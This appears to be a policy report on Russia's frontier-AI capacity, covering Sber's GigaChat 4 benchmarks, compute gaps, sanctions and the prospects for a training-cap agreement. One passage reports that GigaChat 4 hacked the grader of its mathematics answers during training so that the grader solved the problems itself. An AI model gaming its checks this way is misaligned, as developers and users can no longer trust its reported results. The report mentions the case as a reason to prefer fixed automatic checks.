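*The Four-Point Gap* (2026) reports the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 and lists it as the test's leader in February. The DeepSWE figure comes from a copy of the June leaderboard, *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. Gemini 3.5 Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so stronger models had probably passed 37% earlier. Sber may also have run its tests differently, so each lag is uncertain by some months.

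A large gap in scores can correspond to a short lag in time. DeepSWE has the widest gap between GigaChat 4 and DeepSeek's model but the shortest minimum lag in the table, because the best models improved very quickly at long programming tasks during 2026.

A measured lag can also be too small if a developer catches up on tests that the leaders have moved past. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that DeepSeek V3 had practically matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024. But in September OpenAI had already released o1-preview, a reasoning model much better at mathematics, and a lag measured on the older tests would not have reflected this improvement.

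All these lags are measured against public models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so Sber is probably further behind the best existing models than behind the best public ones.

### How can a twentieth of the compute get this close?

More compute improves models gradually. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.05. A developer with a twentieth of the compute and equally good methods would therefore have an error about 16% higher (20^0.05 ≈ 1.16). That gap can make a large difference on hard problems, but the two models might score almost the same on an easy test.

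Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result, with estimates ranging from roughly threefold to sixfold a year. If frontier developers had kept their final runs at 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 20 in compute would correspond to a lag of 20 to 33 months. Sber's lag is shorter, at about a year. Growth in frontier runs explains some of the difference, and Sber's use of other developers' work probably explains much of the rest.

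With its July base model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, Sber caught up with DeepSeek's recent base models in general knowledge and reading, judging by tests that Sber chose. The model averaged 72.3 on those tests before post-training, compared with 71.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 71.5 for an experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2. Published methods such as latent attention, sparse attention and Gated DeltaNet helped Sber get this far without running the failed experiments behind them.

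Post-training explains much of Sber's recent progress. The July card gives GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, released in March, a score of 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 42.6%, and GigaChat 4 scored 80.82% in November when answering without a separate reasoning stage. Pretraining compute at most roughly doubled between GigaChat 3 and GigaChat 4. Even if Sber changed its test software, the improvement is too large to come mainly from longer pretraining. Sber must have trained the model specifically for software engineering tasks, largely with reinforcement learning.

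According to Псковское агентство информации, that training also led GigaChat 4 to hack the system that graded its mathematics answers, so that the grader solved the problems itself instead of checking the model's answers. Sber lists this among the model's achievements. This failure is a reason to trust tests like DeepSWE, where a fixed program checks the result, more than tests marked by another language model.

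Synthetic data, which Sber used heavily for GigaChat 3, saves computing in a different way, because a model learns more from a page of facts when its training data also presents them as questions and answers.

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The copy trained on R1's worked solutions scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics contest, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47%, even though distillation needed much less computing.

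There is no good public evidence of how much Sber has relied on distillation. Its July model card reports comparisons with GPT-5, so its engineers could apparently get answers from that model despite the sanctions, but this doesn't show that they trained on those answers. Distillation is better documented at Yandex, which used other models' programming solutions to train Alice AI Foundation.

Other developers besides Sber have also come close to the frontier with little compute. In *My bets on open models mid 2026*, a summary of his predictions, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he was surprised that the best closed models hadn't pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their developers have. He thinks open-model developers are very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, but that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

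### Why long tasks are harder to catch up on

Small differences in reliability build up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and another 99.5%. They would complete a 20-step task 98% and 90% of the time, and a 200-step task 82% and 37% of the time. This calculation is too simple, because real models can notice a mistake and go back, but it shows how two models that look alike on short tasks can differ greatly on DeepSWE.

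Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models become able to manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length of the tasks closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model a year behind could manage tasks only a fourth to a fifth as long. Mozilla's estimates don't cover GigaChat, so this is only an indication.

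A single round of training on long tasks shouldn't take much of Sber's compute. On the June leaderboard, Gemini 3.5 Flash generated an average of 276,000 tokens per DeepSWE task. If GigaChat 4 made a million attempts of that length, generating the tokens and training on them would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of its pretraining compute. Chips are much less efficient when generating text, so the share of chip time could be several times larger, but Sber could still manage it.

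Finding out what to train on is more expensive, because developers need large numbers of realistic tasks with reliable automatic checks and have to try many mixtures of tasks and rewards. Companies with many users can also learn from how people react to their models' work. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed laboratories could dominate reinforcement learning from user feedback. Sber has many Russian users, but probably has far fewer professional programmers among them than Anthropic or OpenAI do.

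Gref blames the lag on too little capacity to run many experiments in parallel. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of GigaChat 4's pretraining compute, or about 34,000 H100-hours. A cluster of 1,600 H100s could finish about 100 of these in 90 days. Half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could finish more than 50,000 in the same time. No laboratory has that many good ideas, and some experiments depend on the results of others. But OpenAI could test a hundred ideas within a few hours, while Sber would need three months. If Sber used the same cluster for its final training run, experiments would have to stop until the run finished.

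Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, replied to Gref at the same conference that making models larger and better runs into limits, and that how people use them is becoming more important. That is sensible advice for a ministry introducing AI in hospitals, but it looks weak as a forecast about the models themselves, because a model that scores 35% on DeepSWE usually fails at a long programming task, while one that scores 74% usually succeeds.

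### How long would 8,900 chips need for a frontier-scale run?

If one Russian developer had all of the almost 8,900 accelerators from Shreya's 2024 shipments in one well-connected cluster, and each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 ÷ (8,900 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.8 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 11 months. The servers would draw around 12 megawatts before cooling, which many existing Russian data centres could supply.

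At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, the cluster would be interrupted about every six hours, or roughly 1,400 times over the whole run. If each interruption delayed training by half an hour, the run would take about a month longer.

The calculation shows that a training run of this size is physically possible in Russia with the number of chips that one middleman has already delivered, but it isn't evidence that anyone there has such a cluster.

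The result also might not be a frontier model. The developer would have to fix the design and most of the training data at the start, and would finish a year later using methods that others had since improved. If the largest AI site keeps doubling in size every seven months, it would be about three times as large by then. The developer could add newer post-training methods at the end, but would have had no spare chips to test them on.

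A sensible developer would probably train a model for 90 days instead and use the chips for experiments during the rest of the year. In 90 days, the chips could perform 2.8 × 10^25 operations, almost six times GigaChat 4's pretraining compute. OpenAI would still have about 200 times as many chips.

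## What could make Russia a host for frontier training outside an agreement?

An international agreement that capped training runs would make Russia's shortage of chips matter less, because the leading developers could no longer use all their chips on one model. No such agreement exists, and proposals differ on where to set the cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sber's GigaChat 4 took about five times that much compute.

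If an agreement capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, the typical size for a strong 2026 model, Russia would start far below the limit. Outside the agreement, it could become a host for frontier training if sanctions were eased, China helped, a foreign developer moved there, or strong models came to need less compute.

### Would Russia accept limits?

Russian officials support international rules on AI in general, but there is no public sign that they would accept a limit on training. In November 2026, Russia put a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development, and addresses support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The committee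 approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (42 according to Russian state media). The full assembly was due to consider it in December.

The vote is a poor guide to how countries would treat a training cap. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and the EU complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before it had properly begun. The draft also leaves out military AI, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

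Moscow's main complaint is about who controls AI. Its deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said supporters of the UN draft want to develop "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations" (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). In October, deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov criticised Washington for renaming AI "super intelligence", which he saw as part of a strategy of technological dominance (Sputnik, *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). A cap that the United States and China negotiated alone and then presented to other countries would invite the same objection.

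Putin has become more open to rules on AI. In 2024 he said that AI was impossible to ban and that Russia must build its own (Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024)). In October 2026 he said the world needed to work out rules for AI in time (RIA Novosti). On 19 November he met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for the first three-way talks between their countries' leaders, and said afterwards that they had discussed the threats from AI (Парламентская газета's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026)).

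At talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States effectively blocked a binding agreement and had several provisions on human control removed, according to a Washington Post report cited in Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026).

Russia's record on verification is mixed. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 on-site inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. It suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026, but his offer didn't include inspections. Nuclear arms control was back on the agenda at talks in Shenzhen, according to CNA's *Xi, Trump and Putin hold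 unprecedented trilateral talks* (2026).

Russia's record on chemical weapons is a more worrying precedent. In 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Under an AI agreement, too, inspectors could check the clusters a government declared, but the main problem would be any it did not declare.

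Russia would also have a particular reason to refuse inspections of data centres. Inspectors could use the serial numbers on Nvidia chips to trace the dealers who smuggled them in, and the United States could then sanction those dealers. An agreement might need to offer an amnesty for past imports before Sber could safely admit inspectors.

### Sanctions relief after a settlement over Ukraine

A peace settlement could let Russian companies buy accelerators openly, at American prices and with a warranty. Talks are under way but are not close to that point. Ukraine's European allies have agreed on a negotiating format with gradual sanctions relief and a "snapback" that would restore the sanctions if Russia broke the deal (Nowakowsky, 2026, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*). Russia had not accepted the format by 7 December, and nobody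 had set a date for the next round of talks.

The EU's conditions for lifting sanctions include a ceasefire, a territorial settlement and the presence of Western troops in Ukraine, according to РБК's *Die Welt узнала о трех условиях ЕС для снятия санкций с России* (2026). Russia has called the lifting of sanctions one of its conditions for talks (РБК's *Politico раскрыло план переговоров Европы с Россией с отменой санкций* (2026)). The US has already relaxed some restrictions on Russian energy.

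The four working groups in the European format cover territory, ceasefire monitoring, Ukraine's security guarantees and European security, but not technology controls. The American peace plan of November 2025 did include AI. Its thirteenth point, published in Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025), proposed lifting sanctions in stages and a long-term economic cooperation agreement between the United States and Russia, with AI and data centres among the areas listed. Cooperation in those areas could mean anything from joint research to a large sale of chips. CSIS's *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine* notes that the American plan was less specific about lifting sanctions than the draft settlement from the 2022 Istanbul talks.

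The main obstacle to Russia getting the best chips after a settlement is that the controls don't depend only on the war. Washington would have to lift its blocking sanctions on Sber, withdraw its 2022 rule on technology exports to Russia, and exempt Russia from the advanced-chip rule, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Chinese companies need licences for these chips even though China isn't under wartime sanctions. A settlement could therefore leave Russia in roughly China's position, with access to ordinary servers and perhaps to older accelerators.

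If the United States had joined an agreement to limit training, it would have even less reason to supply accelerators to a country outside it. Sanctions relief before the agreement would be more dangerous, because reimposing sanctions can stop new deliveries and spare parts but can't retrieve 14,000 accelerators already running in Russia. Exporters could reduce the risk by delivering in small batches.

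### Chinese chips, or Chinese training in Russia

China could supply the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run with about 3% of Huawei's yearly output. There is no public evidence of a large delivery to Russia, or of a Chinese developer training a frontier model there. China's actions under an agreement would depend mostly on whether it had joined.

If China stayed out of the agreement, its developers could train at home, where they have far larger data centres, more engineers and the chip factories. Russia could offer them little beyond some spare electricity. China's absence would weaken the agreement much more than Russia's. Beijing could still sell Moscow chips as a favour to a partner.

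If China joined the agreement, a sale to Russia would undermine limits that Beijing had accepted for its own companies and give a neighbour the chance to overtake China. China could also enforce the limits better than anyone else, because most of the remaining routes into Russia pass through Chinese manufacturers, dealers or banks. Its membership would probably restrict Russian training more than Russia's own signature would.

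China could join an agreement and then cheat by training in Russia. A Chinese company could place a cluster in Siberia, send the training data over an ordinary fibre line and copy the finished parameters home. Beijing could then deny responsibility. But it would have to trust Russian security services not to copy the model, and Western intelligence agencies already watch trade between the two countries closely. Hiding the run inside one of China's own large data centres looks simpler.

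### A foreign developer that moves to Russia

An agreement would create new demand for hosting from developers whose own governments had forbidden their next training runs. Such a developer could ship its accelerators to Russia, install them at an existing site and fly in its staff. The 1,740 servers needed for a 10^26 FLOP run weigh roughly 250 tonnes, which two or three large cargo planes could carry. Russia has enough electricity to run a cluster of that size.

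Russia could also offer political shelter. It has sheltered the American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden since 2013, and it has a nuclear arsenal and a veto in the UN Security Council. Members of an agreement could threaten a small host country with sanctions or force, but they have already imposed most of their available sanctions on Russia, and attacking a Russian data centre would risk nuclear war.

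A developer that moved to Russia to keep control of its model could lose it to the FSB before training had finished. Russian law gives the state extensive powers to conduct surveillance and access data, as the Atlantic Council points out. The parameters of a model the size of GigaChat 4 take up about 1.4 terabytes in 16-bit form, so anyone with access to the machines could copy them onto a single drive.

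A foreign developer training in Russia could also lose its hardware. In 2023 the Kremlin put the Russian businesses of Danone, Carlsberg and the Finnish energy company Fortum under state-appointed management. Kiselev compares Russia to Iran, where sanctions helped local technology companies grow until members of the elite seized them and many founders gave up. A foreign developer with a billion dollars' worth of scarce chips and no government backing would be an even easier target.

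Sanctions may also make it hard to recruit staff. An American engineer who helped a blocked Russian company train a model could go to prison. In 2022 a US court sentenced the programmer Virgil Griffith to more than five years for violating sanctions on North Korea, after he gave a talk there on cryptocurrency. Most engineers can find well-paid work without that risk.

There is no public evidence that any foreign developer has planned to train a frontier model in Russia to escape an agreement. A developer that wanted to do so would probably try the Gulf or Southeast Asia first. Russia would become attractive only after countries there had joined the agreement or given in to pressure, and then mainly to people who cared more about finishing the model than about owning it.

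### When would a Russian-sized run match today's frontier?

Russia could also wait for training to become cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on a single scale, so that they could compare how much compute models of equal ability had needed in different years. They estimated that better algorithms cut the requirement about sixfold a year. The time needed to make up for a shortage of compute is then

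years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(6).

For GigaChat 4 and a run of 10^26 FLOP, the ratio is about 20, which gives 1.7 years. The table includes a slower rate of threefold a year, and also the outside guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's next model:

| Russian run | Compute | Months to match 10^26 FLOP: sixfold (threefold) | Months to match 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP: sixfold (threefold) |
|---|---|---|---|
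| 1,600 H100s for 90 days | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 20 (33) | 38 (62) |
| 1,600 H100s for a year | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 11 (17) | 29 (47) |
| 8,900 H100s for 90 days | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 (14) | 27 (44) |

With a training run like GigaChat 4's, Sber could match one of this year's typical strong models in August 2028, or in September 2029 at the slower rate, counting from December 2026. It might do so sooner, because it is only about a year behind on test scores and can learn from stronger open-weight models.

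Without an agreement, improved algorithms wouldn't make Russia a host for frontier training. The leading developers would use the same algorithms, many of which they would have invented, and they would have more chips. If the largest AI site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about seven times as large by August 2028.

A cap changes this because members that may not train above 10^26 FLOP can still improve their models with better algorithms but not with more compute, so Russia could close the gap by adding chips. If the agreement is meant to keep anyone from building models above a certain level of ability, a fixed compute limit will also gradually stop preventing this as algorithms improve. After two years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, a run of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. About 900 H100s could do that run in 90 days,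 and Russia already has more than that.

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same speed, which an agreement might prevent. If the agreement restricted the leading laboratories' experiments, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing their methods, Sber would have to find the improvements itself with far fewer chips. Controls on research could therefore slow Russia down more than controls on the size of training runs, which Russia hasn't agreed to.

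### Could outsiders find the site?

A gigawatt site would be impossible to hide. It needs large halls, high-voltage lines, a substation and hundreds of cooling units, and satellites would see them going up for a year or more before training began. A cluster that used the latest algorithms might fit into part of an ordinary data centre:

| Site | Power with cooling | From satellites | In power data | In the supply chain |
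|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 H100s | About 1.4 MW | Looks like any small data centre | Lost in normal variation | About 113 servers, easy to miss |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, with new Nvidia chips | About 32 MW | Visible, but its purpose is unclear | Under 1% of the load that Russian data centres and mines may draw | 1,740 servers, hard to buy unnoticed |
| One gigawatt of computing hardware | About 1.2 GW | Obvious during construction | A major new load in any region | Tens of thousands of servers |

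Satellites could find the building housing the 32-megawatt cluster, and heat-sensing cameras could help estimate its power use, but neither could easily distinguish training from cloud services or cryptocurrency mining. A site beside a nuclear plant would be even harder to assess, because a one-gigawatt reactor releases about two gigawatts of waste heat.

Electricity meters could help reveal training, because thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, and the site's demand can jump by megawatts within seconds. A Russian grid engineer might recognise the pattern, but foreign monitors can't read the meters, and batteries can smooth the jumps. The System Operator publishes only regional totals, and the government could stop publishing those too, as it did with detailed customs statistics.

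Supply-chain monitoring offers the best chance of catching a medium-sized site early. Shreya's servers appeared in commercial trade databases, and intelligence agencies can also follow payments and question dealers. But Bloomberg exposed those shipments about two months after the last one, by which time a 90-day training run could be more than half finished. Monitoring would also miss new training on chips that Russia already owned when the agreement began, so members would need a good estimate of that stock. Current estimates range from about 5,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents.

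Information about a large run can also come from the dozens of engineers involved, many of whom have former colleagues abroad. Sber also publishes its models and describes how it built them, but it might stop if the state took over the project.

### Does it matter if Russia stays out?

At first, probably little could make Russia a host for frontier training outside an agreement. OpenAI alone has around a hundred times as much computing power as all of Russia, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the training that matters. Including Russia from the start would give it a chance to demand sanctions relief, weaken inspections or delay the agreement.

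That case gets weaker with time. If members stopped at 10^26 FLOP, algorithms improved sixfold a year and Sber doubled its cluster every year, Russia's effective compute would grow twelvefold a year and make up a factor of 20 in about 15 months. Yearly doubling is an optimistic assumption, but even without any new chips it would take only 20 months. Training a model that members had agreed was too dangerous to build would be enough to cause trouble, even if Russia didn't lead the world.

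Russia's absence could also weaken the agreement before anyone trained a frontier model in Russia. American and Chinese military planners would ask why they should hold back while Russia didn't, and each side might suspect the other of using Russia to evade the limits. Developers who wanted to avoid the limits could train there too.

An agreement could reasonably start without Russia if it included China and if the United States and China both tightened chip export controls from the first day. Members would then have perhaps one to two years to bring Russia in or lower the cap. Russia might accept a limit it couldn't yet reach in exchange for legal access to chips for hospitals, offices and small models, but it would give up much more by signing once its own training runs approached that limit.
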